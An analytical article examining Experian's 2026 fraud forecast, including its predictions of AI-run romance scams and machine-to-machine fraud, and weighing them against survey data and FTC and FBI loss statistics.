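# Experian's 2026 fraud forecast: AI romance scams, machine-to-machine fraud and the evidence for them

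## What Experian predicted for 2026 and what the predictions rest on

The Future of Fraud Forecast is a list of fraud threats that the credit-reporting company Experian has published early each year since 2021. Credit bureaus collect records of how people and businesses borrow and repay, and lenders buy those records to decide who gets a loan. Morningstar's *Experian PLC*, an investor profile, ranks Experian among the leading bureaus in North America and the United Kingdom. Experian (2026) claims in its annual report to be the largest credit bureau operator in the world. The company also sells software that checks identities and detects fraud, so it has inside knowledge of fraud and a financial interest in how much its customers worry about it.

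Experian published the 2026 edition on 13 January. In the press release, Experian (2026) named the five trends it expected to affect businesses and consumers most during the year, and the headline featured AI agents, fake job candidates and "cyber break-ins". The next day, the magazine of the American Bankers Association (ABA), the trade body of US banks, ran a report headlined *AI romance, 'machine-to-machine' scams among top 2026 fraud trends* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026), which paired the first and last trends on Experian's list. In February, MVSB's *New AI-Driven Scams Among Top Fraud Threats for 2026* (2026), a notice on a bank's website, repeated the pairing but credited the warning to the ABA. It added that AI can analyze social media to tailor a scammer's messages, a detail that appears in neither Experian's release nor the magazine's report.

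Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. The kind that works with text is a language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model on its own can only reply, but one connected to a browser, an email account or a payment card becomes an AI agent, which can carry out a task such as booking a trip. The industry calls such systems "agentic AI". "Bot" is an older and looser word for any program that acts on the internet without a person operating each step, including both a crude script that tries stolen passwords and an AI agent that buys shoes.

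In a romance scam, a criminal fakes a friendship or love affair to obtain money. According to an earlier Experian forecast (2022), the criminal usually makes contact through a dating app or social media, builds intimacy without needing to meet early on, and then asks for money or a "loan" to cover anything from travel to medical bills. In romance-baiting, often called "pig butchering", the criminal wins the victim's trust over time, talks them into an investment scheme and disappears with the money (Experian, 2025). In a relative-in-need scam, the criminal causes panic by posing as a family member who urgently needs help. People have traditionally done the talking in all of these scams, which limits the number of conversations to what each person can hold at once.

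### The five predictions

In the order of the release, Experian predicted the following:

1. **Machine-to-machine mayhem.** So many companies are rushing into agentic AI that their number "will make fraud inevitable and impossible to ignore". Machines will start transactions "without clear ownership of liability", and fraud will reach a "tipping point" that sets off "major conversations and decisions" about liability, regulation and the role of AI agents in commerce.
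2. **Deepfakes outsmart HR.** Employers will unknowingly hire impostors who use AI-written résumés and deepfakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered video, images or voices that pass for a real person.
3. **Smarter homes, scarier threats.** Criminals will exploit smart locks, virtual assistants and other connected devices to take data, watch households and even control doors.
4. **Website cloning will overwhelm fraud teams.** AI tools make it easier to copy a legitimate site and trick its customers, and the copies keep resurfacing after takedown requests.
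5. **Bots will break hearts and bank accounts.** "Emotionally intelligent bots" will carry out romance and relative-in-need scams "without a human behind the keyboard". They will build trust over time, and fraud will "scale faster and become more financially and psychologically damaging".

Kathleen Peters, the chief innovation officer of Experian's North American fraud and identity business, presented the same list in a blog post on the same day, but with slightly different wording. In *Experian’s Future Of Fraud Forecast*, Peters (2026) wrote that the bots "will accelerate the scale of their complex scams", whereas the release has them "carry out" the scams. The blog's prediction is easier to satisfy because it would hold if automated romance scams already existed and only became more common.

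Peters also softened the first prediction in a Digital Journal interview, *From smart homes to agentic AI, how the fraud landscape is evolving*, saying of fraud with AI agents that "a breaking point will likely eventually be reached". That statement gives no date, so Experian should be judged on the release, which makes the forecast for 2026.

### Three meanings of "machine-to-machine"

Experian never defined its phrase, and different readers took it to mean different things.

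The release describes the problem as one of responsibility. When a software agent starts a transaction and something goes wrong, nobody can easily establish who owns the agent, what its purpose was or who should bear the loss. This can happen without a criminal. If a legitimate shopping agent orders the wrong item, the shop and the customer face the same dispute over who pays.

According to Gerut (2026), in the Fortune article *Consumers lost $12.5 billion to fraud last year*, criminals will mix bad bots with the good bots that shop for people. Shops used to be able to treat automated visitors as suspect, but if customers send agents to shop for them, a shop that blocks every bot also turns away buyers. Peters told Fortune that the new question for each visitor is "Is it a good bot or is it a malicious bot?" Before accepting an agent's order, Peters said, a retailer would have to check whether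 a genuine customer or a criminal sent the agent, whether that customer authorized it to buy as well as browse, and whether the order matches what the customer wanted.

ABA Banking Journal described machine-to-machine fraud most bluntly, as "computers scamming other computers". In this description, the victim is a program, such as a shopping agent that pays a fake shop. MVSB gave its customers a different description, in which fraudsters use automated systems to exploit weaknesses. That would also cover much ordinary hacking from well before AI agents.

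These readings call for different evidence. Contracts, lawsuits and payment rules bear on who is liable. Finding out whether shops can tell good bots from bad requires data on web traffic and on payments with stolen cards. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether one program can cheat another, but a positive result would not show whether criminals do it for money. A definition that covers all the frauds in question is fraud in a transaction where software acts on both sides, whether the agent is the criminal's tool or the party deceived. It excludes agents' honest mistakes, which raise the liability question but are not fraud. Most of the cases fall within agentic commerce, shopping in which an AI agent chooses, orders or pays on a person's behalf.

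### Claims that can be checked

The two headline predictions contain six claims that evidence from 2026 could support or undermine.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No human takes part in the romance scam | Records of conversations that software ran from the first message to the request for money | Scam operations that still employ people to chat, with AI as a writing or translation aid |
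| The fraud scales faster | Victims or losses growing faster than before, with signs that automation is the reason | Flat or falling numbers, or growth that began before the bots |
| The harm grows | Larger losses per victim, or worse psychological injury | Losses and injuries much like those of earlier years |
| Fraud through AI agents becomes common | Many recorded losses in real transactions | Demonstrations by researchers with few or no real victims |
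| Liability is unclear | Disputes in which customer, shop, bank and AI company each deny responsibility | Laws, contracts or payment rules that already settle who pays |
| 2026 brings a "tipping point" | Rulings, laws or binding industry rules that agent fraud provoked during the year | Talk without decisions, or decisions with other causes |

"Without a human behind the keyboard" most naturally means that no person takes part in the conversation, since somebody still has to set up the software and collect the money. Experian did not state how many scams would run this way. A single documented case would therefore make the sentence literally true, but it would be little evidence that such scams were widespread, as a reader of the headlines might expect.

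Higher fraud losses are weak evidence for the "scale faster" prediction unless something ties the increase to bots. Losses can rise because criminals have automated their work, but also because more people invest online or more victims come forward.

For the tipping point, Experian predicted "conversations and decisions" about the liability of AI agents. Conversations were close to certain in a year when large companies were selling such agents, and Experian started some of them itself. The prediction therefore has real content only in its claim that decisions would be made.

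### What the forecast rests on

Experian published the forecast as a press release, a blog post and an infographic, and followed it with a webinar on 5 February. Experian does not explain in the release, post or infographic how it chose the five threats, how many candidates it considered or who made the choice. It gives no probability for any prediction and no threshold for deciding whether one came true.

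The release and the infographic cite two figures on the size of the problem: consumers lost $12.5 billion in 2024, and nearly 60% of companies saw fraud losses rise from 2024 to 2025. The infographic attributes the first to "FTC data", meaning the Federal Trade Commission, and the second to "Experian data". Both figures cover past fraud of every kind, without separating frauds that used AI from those that did not. Even if they are accurate, they don't measure fraud involving romance bots or shopping agents.

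The webinar announcement, Experian's *2026 Future of Fraud Forecast* (2026), offers insights into new technologies, new weaknesses and the strategies that fraud managers should prioritize. It does not mention a method either. The two speakers were Peters and Nash Ali, head of strategy at NeuroID, an Experian-owned company that detects fraud from people's online behavior.

In interviews, Peters also said that 72% of business leaders expected AI-generated fraud and deepfakes to be a major challenge by 2026. The figure comes from a survey Experian ran in the spring of 2025. It measures what managers feared, and reading a forecast like this one every January may well shape those fears.

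A separate group at Experian publishes a yearly forecast about data breaches, which is more careful than the fraud forecast. The *2026 Data Breach Industry Forecast* warns that its authors are "looking into our crystal ball" and that nobody should rely on the predictions as formal advice. The fraud release has no such warning, and Peters's blog post calls the fraud forecast "a trusted guide for the industry". The breach forecast also makes at least one measurable prediction. It attributes roughly 68% to 95% of breaches to human error, depending on the study, and predicts that AI agents may overtake human error as the leading cause. That prediction is bold and may well be wrong, but it can be checked, and nothing in the two headline fraud predictions is as definite.

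### A forecast from a seller of fraud detection

Experian earns money when companies worry about fraud. In its annual report, it tells investors that fraud is growing in scale and sophistication, that AI applications create new vulnerabilities, and that these trends make its own data and identity checks "increasingly critical". It estimates its potential market at more than $155 billion and cites the growing need for fraud prevention as one reason. Experian's *Full-year results FY26* (2026) reported revenue of $8.4 billion for the year to March 2026 and listed fraud prevention among the areas that drove growth in its sales to businesses.

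Experian uses the forecast to help sell its fraud-prevention products. In the release, it urges organizations to adopt "multilayered, AI-powered fraud prevention strategies" and then links to its own products of that kind. The download page for Experian's *2026 Future of Fraud Forecast* (2026) includes a form for booking a call with a representative. Experian went further in the 2025 edition, predicting that companies would find behavioral analytics indispensable against a new generation of bots and naming NeuroID's behavioral analytics a few paragraphs later.

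On 30 April 2026, three and a half months after predicting confusion over who stands behind an AI agent, Experian (2026) announced a service called Agent Trust. It links a verified consumer and their device to a particular agent, and issues a digital token that confirms the person's identity and rates the risk of the transaction. A registry scores agents on their behavior over time. Experian calls the approach "Know Your Agent", after the "know your customer" checks that banks make when someone opens an account. The service addresses the first threat on the January list, and Peters spoke for the company about both the forecast and the service.

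The predictions may still be right. Experian screens transactions for thousands of lenders and shops, so it may notice a new kind of fraud before the police or the FTC do, and it is normal for such a company to build products against the threats it expects. But Experian shares none of what it sees. The release contains no count of attacks by AI agents on its clients and no case of a romance scam that software conducted alone, so readers have to rely on the word of a company that gains if they are alarmed.

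Experian estimates in the release that its products helped clients avoid $19 billion in fraud losses worldwide in 2025. This figure calls for particular caution because Experian's earlier figures appear inconsistent. In January 2025, it put the losses avoided in 2024 at $15 billion. In a July 2025 release, Experian (2025) put the losses avoided "last year", which ordinarily means 2024, at $19 billion, the same figure it later gave for 2025.

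There may be an innocent explanation, since Experian's financial year ends in March and "last year" in July may have meant the twelve months to March 2025. But Experian doesn't explain in any of these releases how it arrives at the estimate, and by April 2026 it had widened the figure to "$15–19 billion" a year. The method matters because nobody can observe a loss that didn't happen, so someone has to guess what thieves would have taken if the client had used no software, or a competitor's. Experian's product page for Agent Trust, *Trust is the foundation of agentic commerce*, nevertheless cites the $19 billion for 2025 as a reason to buy.

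### How earlier editions fared

American Banker's *Experian warns of facial recognition, synthetic ID fraud* (2021) called the list that began the series in January 2021 Experian's first-ever fraud predictions. Experian (2021) ranked "Frankenstein faces" first, predicting that criminals would use AI to combine several people's features to fool facial recognition. Peters told the newspaper that Experian had not yet seen a case. The company had inferred from the tools' capabilities that criminals would use them this way within the year.

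Experian has since returned to variations on the idea. For 2024, Experian (2024) predicted that fraudsters might use generative AI to give stolen identities a convincing social media presence. In its breach forecast for 2026, the company asks readers to "imagine" false identities complete with documents, voice and video that nobody could tell from real people. Five years after the first warning, Experian was still placing a fuller version of the threat in the future. It may have been right about the direction, but it was much less reliable about the timing, which is most of what a yearly forecast claims to predict.

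The 2024 edition also warned of "empty returns", in which a customer claims a refund and sends back an empty box. The industry calls fraud by customers themselves "first-party fraud". LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *First-Party Fraud Surpasses Scams to Become the Leading Form of Global Attacks* (2025) put first-party fraud at 36% of reported fraud on the company's network in 2024, up from 15% in 2023. The increase is consistent with the prediction but weak evidence for it, because the category covers far more than empty returns, a larger share doesn't necessarily mean more cases, and LexisNexis, like Experian, sells fraud detection.

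The evidence on Experian's 2025 predictions is mixed. Experian expected "everyday people" to commit more fraud after seeing it on social media, and LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *2026 Fraud and Identity Trends* reported that first-party fraud had doubled in the last year. Experian also expected pig-butchering gangs to produce results faster and dupe people more easily, but a long-running annual study of US identity fraud, which the website nocash.ro summarized, found that romance scams, including pig butchering, declined 41% in 2025 among the scam types that victims identified. Other sources may disagree, because victims report to different bodies and describe the same crime in different ways. Still, a fall of that size weakens the case for the prediction, which Experian renewed and strengthened a year later.

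Experian was already forecasting romance scams in 2022, when it predicted that they would "continue to see an uptick" and did not mention AI. They appeared again in 2025, in the items on cryptocurrency and pig butchering. The 2026 edition adds the claim that AI will replace the person typing the messages. A rise in romance scam losses in 2026 would confirm the 2022 prediction, but would not by itself confirm the new claim about AI.

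None of Experian's fraud forecast releases from 2022 to 2026 reviews the previous year's predictions. Experian has done more to review its breach forecasts. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Breaches, Hacks and Scams* (2017) reported that Experian had issued scorecards on its breach predictions for that year, and in the tenth edition, for 2023, Experian promised a candid account of "where we missed the mark" over nine years. But the 2026 breach forecast reviews only two of the five predictions for 2025, both as successes. It omits the other three, including an attack on the power supply of a country's cloud computing. Its evidence that more teenagers were turning to hacking includes the share of American teenagers who had been cyberbullied.

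## The survey behind the "nearly 60% of companies" figure

In its forecast, Experian cited only "Experian data" for its claim about companies. Fortune (2026) repeated the claim in the same sentence as the FTC's total for consumer losses, so a reader could easily mistake it for a government statistic. The figure almost certainly comes from a survey that Experian published half a year before the forecast. *Traversing trust, technology, and the shifting identity landscape* (2025), Experian's tenth annual US identity and fraud report, found that "nearly 60%" of businesses reported higher fraud losses than the year before. The 72% figure that Peters quoted in interviews comes from the same report. Another business survey that Experian commissioned in 2025 found 64% but included no US companies, and the next US survey took place in April 2026, three months after the forecast.

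Experian ran the US survey in March and April 2025. Managers who answered then had seen at most four months of 2025, so they could not compare the whole year with 2024. They probably compared 2024 with 2023, or the latest twelve months with the twelve before. In its July 2025 press release, Experian (2025) called the increase "year-over-year" and listed the main types of fraud that companies had experienced "last year", which suggests that many of the answers were about 2024. But Experian later wrote of "higher fraud losses in 2025" on the report's web page, and of an increase "from 2024 to 2025" in the forecast.

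### Who answered

The respondents came from more than 200 US businesses with yearly revenue from $10 million to over $1 billion. Experian lists retail banks, fintechs (companies that offer financial services through software), consumer electronics firms, payment providers and "many other companies from a range of verticals". The $10 million floor excludes most American businesses, so "nearly 60% of companies" refers to mid-sized and large firms. Several of the listed industries also move money as part of their business, so they probably attract more fraud than a typical employer does.

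Experian does not disclose the exact number of respondents, how it found them, what jobs they held or how it worded the question. It also does not give dollar amounts, the precise percentage behind "nearly 60%" or the share of companies whose losses fell.

The next year's edition, Experian's *Navigating fraud, AI and the future of digital trust* (2026), charts several results by industry. For retail banks, consumer electronics firms and two kinds of retailer, every percentage in those charts matches a whole number of firms out of 30, after rounding. For example, 57% is 17 out of 30, and 23% is 7 out of 30. Experian most likely set a quota of 30 firms for each of these industries, regardless of how many such firms exist in the country. If it built the 2025 sample in the same way, the overall percentage depends partly on which industries it chose and how large it made each quota.

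Even a random sample of 200 would have a 95% margin of error of just under 7 percentage points either way. The standard error of a percentage is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share found and n is the number of respondents. With p = 0.6 and n = 200, it is about 0.035, and multiplying by 1.96 gives the margin. The true share would then probably lie between 53% and 67%, which is still a majority.

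That margin of error covers only chance in which companies were sampled. It leaves out any bias from companies with a fraud problem being more willing to answer a fraud survey, or from managers who guess because they don't have the accounts in front of them.

### What "higher losses" can mean

The survey figure is the share of companies that reported higher losses, so a firm that lost $1,000 more than the year before counts the same as one that lost $10 million more. Total losses could fall even if 60% of firms lost slightly more, as long as the other 40% lost much less.

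Fraud losses also rise when sales grow, even if the risk stays the same. If an online shop sells $100 million of goods in one year and loses 0.5% of that to fraud, it loses $500,000. If it sells $110 million the next year and again loses 0.5%, it loses $550,000 and would truthfully report that its losses rose, although each dollar of sales was as risky as before. Even if better defenses cut the rate to 0.48%, the shop would lose $528,000 and still report an increase. Inflation has the same effect because it raises the dollar value of both sales and thefts. Sales growth probably explains some of the answers Experian received, since it described many of the companies as being "in growth mode".

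The losses also include every kind of fraud. In the 2025 survey, 39% of businesses named identity theft, 37% named scams on payment apps that people use to send each other money, and 35% named first-party fraud. Experian published no estimate of how much of the money went to criminals who used AI. In the report, it describes AI agents as useful tools for businesses and as something fraudsters could exploit, but it gives no survey results for either point.

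The 72% figure is about AI, but it measures only what business leaders expected. In the same survey, 63% felt confident they could deal with AI-generated fraud and deepfakes. That result does not appear in Peters's interviews or the forecast.

A year later, Experian asked businesses which frauds they had encountered in 2025, and 34% named fraud related to generative AI. In slides for a webinar on the 2026 report, Experian (2026) ranked it fourth, behind payment fraud, first-party fraud and identity theft. The two percentages come from different questions, so the gap between them does not prove that the fears were exaggerated. A company may also fail to recognize AI fraud, since a phishing email written by a language model can look just like one written by a person.

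### The same answer a year later

In April 2026, when companies could compare all of 2025 with all of 2024, the polling firm HarrisX surveyed more than 200 US businesses for Experian. According to Experian, the share reporting higher losses was again 60% (19% significantly higher and 41% somewhat higher), while the other 40% said their losses were about the same or lower. The forecast's claim about 2025 may therefore have been roughly right, but Experian made it before collecting this data.

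The comparison period is still unclear, because Experian reports the new result against "previous years". One manager might have compared with 2024 and another with the average since the pandemic. In the webinar slides, Experian shortened the finding further, to 60% of businesses saying that "fraud has increased". A company can see more fraud and still lose less money if it blocks more attacks than before. The slides also give the share of businesses expecting bigger fraud budgets as 74%, compared with 77% in the report.

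Two results of about 60% do not show that fraud is accelerating. If the losses of 60 companies out of 100 grew by 5% in one year and by 50% in the next, the result would be 60% both times. It would also be 60% both times if growth slowed from 50% to 5%. The split between "significantly" and "somewhat" higher losses could have helped to distinguish these cases, but Experian published it only for 2026. A modest change in the share would not have meant much either, because with about 200 companies in each survey, the margin of error on the difference between the two results is nearly 10 points.

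If the managers answered accurately, fraud did not ease at most of the surveyed companies in either year. That fits Experian's general message that fraud is a growing problem, but it neither supports nor undermines the prediction that fraud will "scale faster" because of bots.

### Surveys elsewhere give similar majorities

Experian also commissioned Forrester Consulting, a market research company, to survey 979 senior fraud managers in July 2025. They worked in financial services, telecommunications and online retail in nine countries: Australia, Denmark, Germany, India, Italy, New Zealand, Norway, South Africa and Spain. Experian (2026) reported that 64% had seen losses rise over the past year. The sample is nearly five times as large as the US one, so its margin for random error is only about 3 points, but the survey has the same weakness as the US one in what it counts. Experian also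 describes the result as 64% of businesses in "EMEA & Asia Pacific" (Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia Pacific), which covers most of the world, although the survey included only nine countries.

PYMNTS's *57% of Firms in Payment-Heavy Industries Face More Fraud* (2026) adds a result from August 2026 on payment fraud alone. All these percentages may be similar because fraud is rising in many places at once, or because most managers would answer "more" in almost any year in which their business grew.

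TransUnion, another large credit bureau that sells fraud prevention, asked a more informative question when it surveyed companies about the share of revenue they lost to fraud. American Banker's *Survey: U.S. businesses report losing 10% of revenue to fraud* puts the average U.S. answer at 9.8% for 2025, up from 6.7% in 2024. This looks like the acceleration that Experian's survey could not detect.

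The size of the reported losses is hard to believe, however. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Digital Fraud Costs Companies Worldwide 7.7% of Annual Revenue* (2025), the 200 American companies lost an estimated $114 billion, an average of $570 million each. The total is about seven times what all victims reported to the FBI for 2024. Many retailers would make no profit if they lost a tenth of their revenue.

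A survey by Alloy, which also sells fraud prevention, found much smaller losses. Alloy surveyed 486 leaders at banks, credit unions and fintechs in October 2024, and just under a third said their direct fraud losses exceeded $1 million in a year, American Banker reported in the same article. TransUnion's respondents may work for much larger companies. They may also have included the cost of prevention or of failed attempts, or guessed too high.

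The rise could still be real if managers overestimate by the same proportion every year. But with 200 American respondents, a few extreme answers can change the average a lot, and TransUnion's worldwide results come from a changing group of countries. TransUnion (2024) surveyed 801 leaders in Canada, India, the United Kingdom and the United States, who put their losses at an average of 6.5% of revenue. For *Digital Identity Risk Accelerates Fraud Losses* (2025), TransUnion surveyed 1,200 leaders, adding Hong Kong and the Philippines, and the average rose to 7.7%. Leaders in the two added places reported below-average losses, so including them cannot explain the increase and probably made it look smaller.

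The average then fell to nearly 7% in TransUnion's June 2026 survey, according to EconoTimes' *TransUnion Says 81% of Suspected Digital Fraud Involved Existing Customer Interactions* (2026). The sample had changed again, to fraud and risk managers at large consumer-facing organizations in eight markets, according to Pogorelec's *Synthetic identities leave US lenders with $2.4 billion in fraud exposure* (2026). The drop may come from the new sample, so it does not establish that companies lost less in 2026. By the same reasoning, the earlier rise does not prove that losses were accelerating.

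### Fewer suspicious transactions, higher reported losses

TransUnion also screens online transactions for its business customers, which gives it data that do not depend on managers' memories. Suspected fraud made up 5.0% of these transactions in the first half of 2023, 4.8% in the first half of 2024 and 3.8% in the first half of 2025. TransUnion's *The Impersonation Epidemic Drives Costly Fraud Attacks* (2026) gives 3.8% for 2025 as a whole. The drop from 4.8% to 3.8%, about a fifth, came over roughly the same period in which managers reported a sharp rise in losses.

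The definition of the rate explains part of the puzzle. TransUnion's *Canadian Business Leaders Say Fraud Cost Their Businesses 7.2% of Equivalent Revenues* (2025) counts a transaction as suspected fraud if the business refused it on the spot because it looked fraudulent, or found it fraudulent after an investigation. Violations of company policy count too, even if nobody tried to steal anything. Most importantly, the rate includes blocked attempts that cost the business nothing. Losses depend on how many attempts succeed and how much money each of those takes, as this invented example shows.

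| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Suspected fraud rate | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| Suspected frauds | 48,000 | 38,000 |
| Share that succeed before the business notices | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Successful frauds | 480 | 570 |
| Average loss | $200 | $200 |
| Total loss | $96,000 | $114,000 |

Suspected fraud falls by about a fifth here, while losses rise by almost as much. Either a higher success rate or a larger average theft could explain why losses rise as suspected fraud falls.

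Growth in honest transactions could also explain part of the falling rate, but at most part, because the number of suspected frauds fell too in several industries. TransUnion found 64% fewer in retail and 20% fewer in financial services in the first half of 2025 than in the first half of 2024. Account takeover, in which a criminal gets into somebody else's account, rose by 21%. On dating sites and forums, where many romance scams begin, suspected fraud fell by 33% worldwide but rose by 68% in Canada. TransUnion's *As AI-Driven Fraud Grows More Sophisticated, Advanced Digital Defense Becomes Essential* (2026) reports that it rose by 7% on these sites in the United States over the whole of 2025, while it fell by 41% in retail.

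TransUnion has explained the overall decline in two ways. In October 2025, Patrick Boudreau, its head of fraud solutions in Canada, called the Canadian decline "encouraging" and said that better security and greater awareness were helping. In April 2026, TransUnion warned that the decline might instead reflect criminals using AI for more profitable tactics. The growth in account takeover is consistent with a move to more profitable crimes, but it doesn't show that AI caused the move. TransUnion also sells fraud detection, and the second explanation gives customers a reason to buy more of it despite the decline.

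The managers and the screening software also cover different crimes. A business may lose money to forged paper checks, which American Banker highlighted as having the largest yearly increase in losses, but a system that monitors online transactions will not detect them. Both may miss scams in which the customer makes the payment. A romance scam victim logs in from their own phone, passes every identity check and sends the money willingly, so the software may find nothing suspicious. Unless the bank refunds the customer, it has no loss of its own to report in a survey.

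## What complaints and victim surveys show about losses

Victims whose losses don't appear in a company's accounts can still report them to the government. In the United States, they can complain to the FTC, which enforces consumer protection law, or to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes reports of online crime from people and businesses. Both agencies publish each year's totals the following year, so full-year figures for 2026 will not appear until 2027. The 2025 figures give a baseline for Experian's forecast but cannot confirm or refute it.

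The FTC keeps its reports in a database called the Consumer Sentinel Network. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), an FTC statement to Congress, says that consumers file some of these reports directly with the FTC and that the rest come from nearly 180 other sources, including state attorneys general, companies such as Microsoft and Western Union, and IC3. Some losses therefore appear in both agencies' totals, and adding the totals would count them twice.

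The FBI and FTC totals also cover different things. AARP (2026), an advocacy group for older Americans, says that the FBI collects reports of internet crime, while the FTC deals with consumer scams more broadly. The total in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* includes $3.0 billion from "business email compromise", in which criminals use hijacked email accounts or fake messages to divert payments, often from companies. It also includes almost $1.6 billion from people outside the United States.

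Both agencies miss most victims. In a survey for Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), 79% of victims said they had told at least one organization about the scam, usually a bank, but only 13% had told the FTC or federal law enforcement. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites a Gallup finding that 75% of those who did not report a scam did not think reporting would help them get their money back.

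### Reported losses rose by about a quarter

The FTC's total for reported fraud losses rose about 27%, from the $12.5 billion that Experian cited for 2024 to $15.9 billion in 2025. Experian's 2026 fraud report gives the increase as 32.5% because it rounds the 2024 total down to $12 billion.

In a later press release, the FTC (2026) put the rise at about 25%. It had probably received more reports about 2024 by then, since another AARP (2026) article gives the FTC's total for that year as $12.8 billion. Losses reported to the FBI rose by 26%, from $16.6 billion to $20.9 billion.

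Some of the increase may reflect better reporting. Consumer watchdogs have noticed that victims are more willing to come forward than they used to be, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. The FTC also added 70 data sources in 2025, including toll authorities and courts, according to its *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026). *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025) reports that by autumn, 44 sources in 34 states were sending complaints about toll scams.

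These additions probably explain more of the growth in reports, from 2.6 million to 3 million, than of the growth in losses, because fake toll demands are usually for small sums. Reported losses to investment scams rose from $5.7 billion to $7.9 billion, which accounts for about two thirds of the overall increase in losses.

A small share of people account for most of the money reported lost. According to the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), 13% of the people who reported losing money in 2024 had lost $10,000 or more, and they accounted for 93% of the dollars reported lost.

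### Estimates of the losses nobody reported

The FTC has estimated that consumers lost as much as $195.9 billion to fraud in 2024, more than 15 times the reported amount. It divided the reported losses by the share of victims it assumed had complained. For example, if 2% of victims report losses totaling $1 million, the estimate for all victims is $50 million.

The reporting rates come from a study by Devesh Raval, an FTC economist, who compared customer records from nine FTC fraud cases with the complaints on file. On average, 2.0% of victims had complained in cases where the average loss was under $1,000, and 6.7% in cases where it was higher. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so the study gives no direct evidence about victims with losses that large, who account for nearly all the money. The FTC therefore also made a low estimate, which assumes that all of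 those victims complained.

| Loss per person | Reported in 2024 | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | $7.7 billion (2.0% report) | $7.7 billion (2.0% report) |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | $11.8 billion (6.7% report) | $11.8 billion (6.7% report) |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | about $176 billion (6.7% report) | $11.8 billion (100% report) |
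| **All losses** | **about $12.8 billion** | **$195.9 billion** | **$31.3 billion** |

The two estimates differ by more than $160 billion because they assume different values for one unknown reporting rate. The FTC calls the low figure "very conservative", and it surely is, since some people who lose their savings tell nobody. But the high figure assumes that someone who lost $200,000 is no more likely to complain than someone who lost $2,000, which is also hard to believe.

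The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, uses a simpler method in *The Scam Economy* (2026) to estimate 2025 losses at $148.2 billion. It multiplies the FBI's $20.9 billion by 7.1, because about 14% of financial fraud victims in a 2017 federal survey had reported to law enforcement (1 divided by 0.14 is about 7.1).

That rate is old, and it covers only individuals, while the FBI's total also includes business losses. It also measures the share of victims who report, not the share of dollars lost. If victims with larger losses report more often, unreported losses are smaller on average, and multiplying by 7.1 overstates the total. The federation considers its multiplier conservative because other studies have found reporting rates of 4% to 5%, but the same objection applies to those rates.

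The Consumer Federation of America estimates that scam losses, including unreported ones, grew 25.8% from the $119 billion or more that the first edition of its report, in March, gave for 2024. It applied the same multiplier to the FBI's figures for both years, so its estimate grew at the same rate as those figures. The report provides no independent evidence that unreported losses grew too.

### A survey in which scam losses fell by 45%

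Surveys can reach victims who never complained. Javelin Strategy & Research, a financial-industry research firm, surveys about 5,000 American adults every year. *2026 Identity Fraud Study* (Sando, 2026) reports that scam losses fell by 45% in 2025. The total dropped from $19.5 billion to $10.7 billion, according to *The Decrease in Identity Fraud and Scam Losses Might Be an Omen* (Digital Transactions, 2026). The number of victims fell from 22 million to 19 million, and the average loss from $868 to $579.

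In 2025, Javelin's total was about a third smaller than the FTC's, even though it is meant to include losses that nobody reported. The survey must therefore be missing a lot of money, most likely because very large losses are too rare to show up in it. The FBI received complaints from 18,589 people who each lost more than $100,000 in cases involving cryptocurrency. The United States has more than 260 million adults, so a random sample of 5,010 would on average include fewer than one of these people. Even if ten times as many people had suffered such losses, the sample would include only three or four of them.

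The survey and the complaints may both be right about the direction of losses. If small, common scams became rarer or cheaper while large investment losses grew, Javelin could record a fall and the FTC a rise. But changes in Javelin's questions may explain part of its fall. Sando attributes the decline to "clearer scam definitions", greater public awareness and the work of industry task forces, and notes that Javelin refines its questions for scam victims every year. If the new wording excluded cases the old wording included, the total would fall even if criminals took just as much.

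Sando does not treat the fall as proof that people are safer, and subtitled the study "The Illusion of Progress". Sando told Digital Transactions that nearly a third of victims gave the scammer information such as bank details, which criminals may use later. That is a reasonable warning about future losses, but it doesn't explain why complaints and survey answers moved in opposite directions in the same year.

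A second survey, conducted by Gallup in January and February 2026, questioned 5,173 adults (Ash, 2026, *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*). It found fewer victims than Javelin, 15.1 million, but estimated their losses at $68 billion, more than six times Javelin's total. That is an average of about $4,500 per victim, compared with Javelin's $579. Each survey would have included only about 300 to 400 victims, so a few people with large losses could change the estimated total by billions of dollars. Gallup asked only about losses in 2025, so its survey cannot show whether losses rose or fell.

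### Romance scams

The FTC reported in a consumer alert that romance scam losses rose 22% in 2025 to "$1.48 million". It must have meant billion, because Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* gives the FTC's total for the first nine months of that year as $1.16 billion. The trade publication PYMNTS repeated the mistake in *FTC Sounds Alarm as Imposter Scams Steal $3.5 Billion*.

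The alert also gives a loss of $2,020 per person, which is probably the median rather than the average. NordVPN's *The cost of heartbreak* (2026), which uses the FTC's data for the same nine months, counts 33,914 people who lost money and gives a median of about $2,050. Dividing the $1.16 billion in losses by that number gives an average of about $34,000. Half of the victims lost about $2,000 or less, while a minority lost enough to pull the average far above the median.

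The FBI's "confidence/romance" category covers anyone tricked by a false romantic, friendly or family relationship, including grandparents who send money to a fake grandchild. It therefore includes both kinds of scam in Experian's fifth prediction. But the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type, so it probably records many romance-baiting cases as investment fraud. The table shows both categories, and its averages include complaints in which nobody lost money.

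| FBI complaints | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance: complaints | 17,823 | 17,910 | 23,159 | +29% |
| Romance: losses | $653 million | $672 million | $929 million | +38% |
| Romance: average loss | $36,600 | $37,500 | $40,100 | +7% |
| Investment: complaints | 39,570 | 47,919 | 72,984 | +52% |
| Investment: losses | $4.6 billion | $6.6 billion | $8.6 billion | +32% |
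| Investment: average loss | $115,500 | $137,100 | $118,500 | −14% |

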